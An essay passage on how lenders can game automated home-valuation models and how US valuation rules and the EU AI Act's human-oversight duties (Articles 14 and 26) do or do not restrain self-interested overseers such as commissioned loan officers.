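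Suppose a family wants to borrow $256,000, and the lender allows loans of up to 80 per cent of a home's value. Three valuation models put the house at $290,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The loan is within the limit only at the highest estimate, where it is exactly 80 per cent of the value. A loan officer who is allowed to choose among the models will pick that one. She will have falsified nothing, and each model may be accurate on average.

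A lender can prevent this by having someone outside the sales department choose the model before anyone sees a valuation. The agencies let lenders design controls to suit their size and risks, so the rule does not require this or any other specific measure. A lender that profits as an organisation from high valuations therefore decides for itself how strictly to guard against them.

American law is more specific about human valuers than about valuation models. Federal lending rules forbid anyone to pressure a valuer to reach a particular figure. A lender can satisfy the rules on conflicts of interest by keeping sales staff out of the choice of valuer, making sure the valuer does not report to them, and not basing the valuer's pay on the value reported. But the rules' definition of a valuation excludes estimates that a model produces on its own. The 2025 rule partly fills that gap, in more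 general terms.

Such separation has worked with human appraisers, but it had a drawback. In *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct on Appraisal and Mortgage Outcomes* (2016), Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura studied a 2009 code that stopped loan officers from choosing the appraisers for many American mortgages. Inflated valuations became less common, but low ones became much more common, which made it harder for people to get a mortgage during the housing crisis. No published study appears to have measured whether the rule on automated valuations has had either effect.

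### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on oversight by a competent and attentive person. Its strictest duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. A system that recommends where to open shops or build a warehouse would normally not be classed as high-risk, even if a bad decision would harm many people.

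Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its recommendation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

These powers help an overseer who follows the machine because she is tired or trusts it too much, but they do less to restrain one who wants a particular answer. A loan officer on commission can override the system when it rejects applicants who would earn her money, and leave its mistakes alone when they benefit her. She would still meet the requirement that she be able to depart from the machine's recommendation, and a reminder about automation bias might give her another reason to distrust its rejections.

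Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This resembles effective challenge, except that the article does not require the overseer to be independent of those who stand to gain. For example, a bank could assign oversight to its head of sales if she had the right training.

Two other duties in Article 26 could indirectly expose self-serving use. Organisations must ensure that the input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record every run, an investigator could find a loan officer who kept changing the debts entered for a customer until the system approved the loan. But logs kept for only six months may be deleted before the loan defaults.

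For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even there, it does not require the second person to have different incentives from the first.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

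The European Union's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 requires lenders to avoid conflicts of interest when they pay the staff who assess whether borrowers can afford a mortgage. In particular, lenders may not tie that pay to the number or proportion of applications accepted. The restriction applies whether a loan officer relies on a chatbot, a scoring formula or her own judgement.
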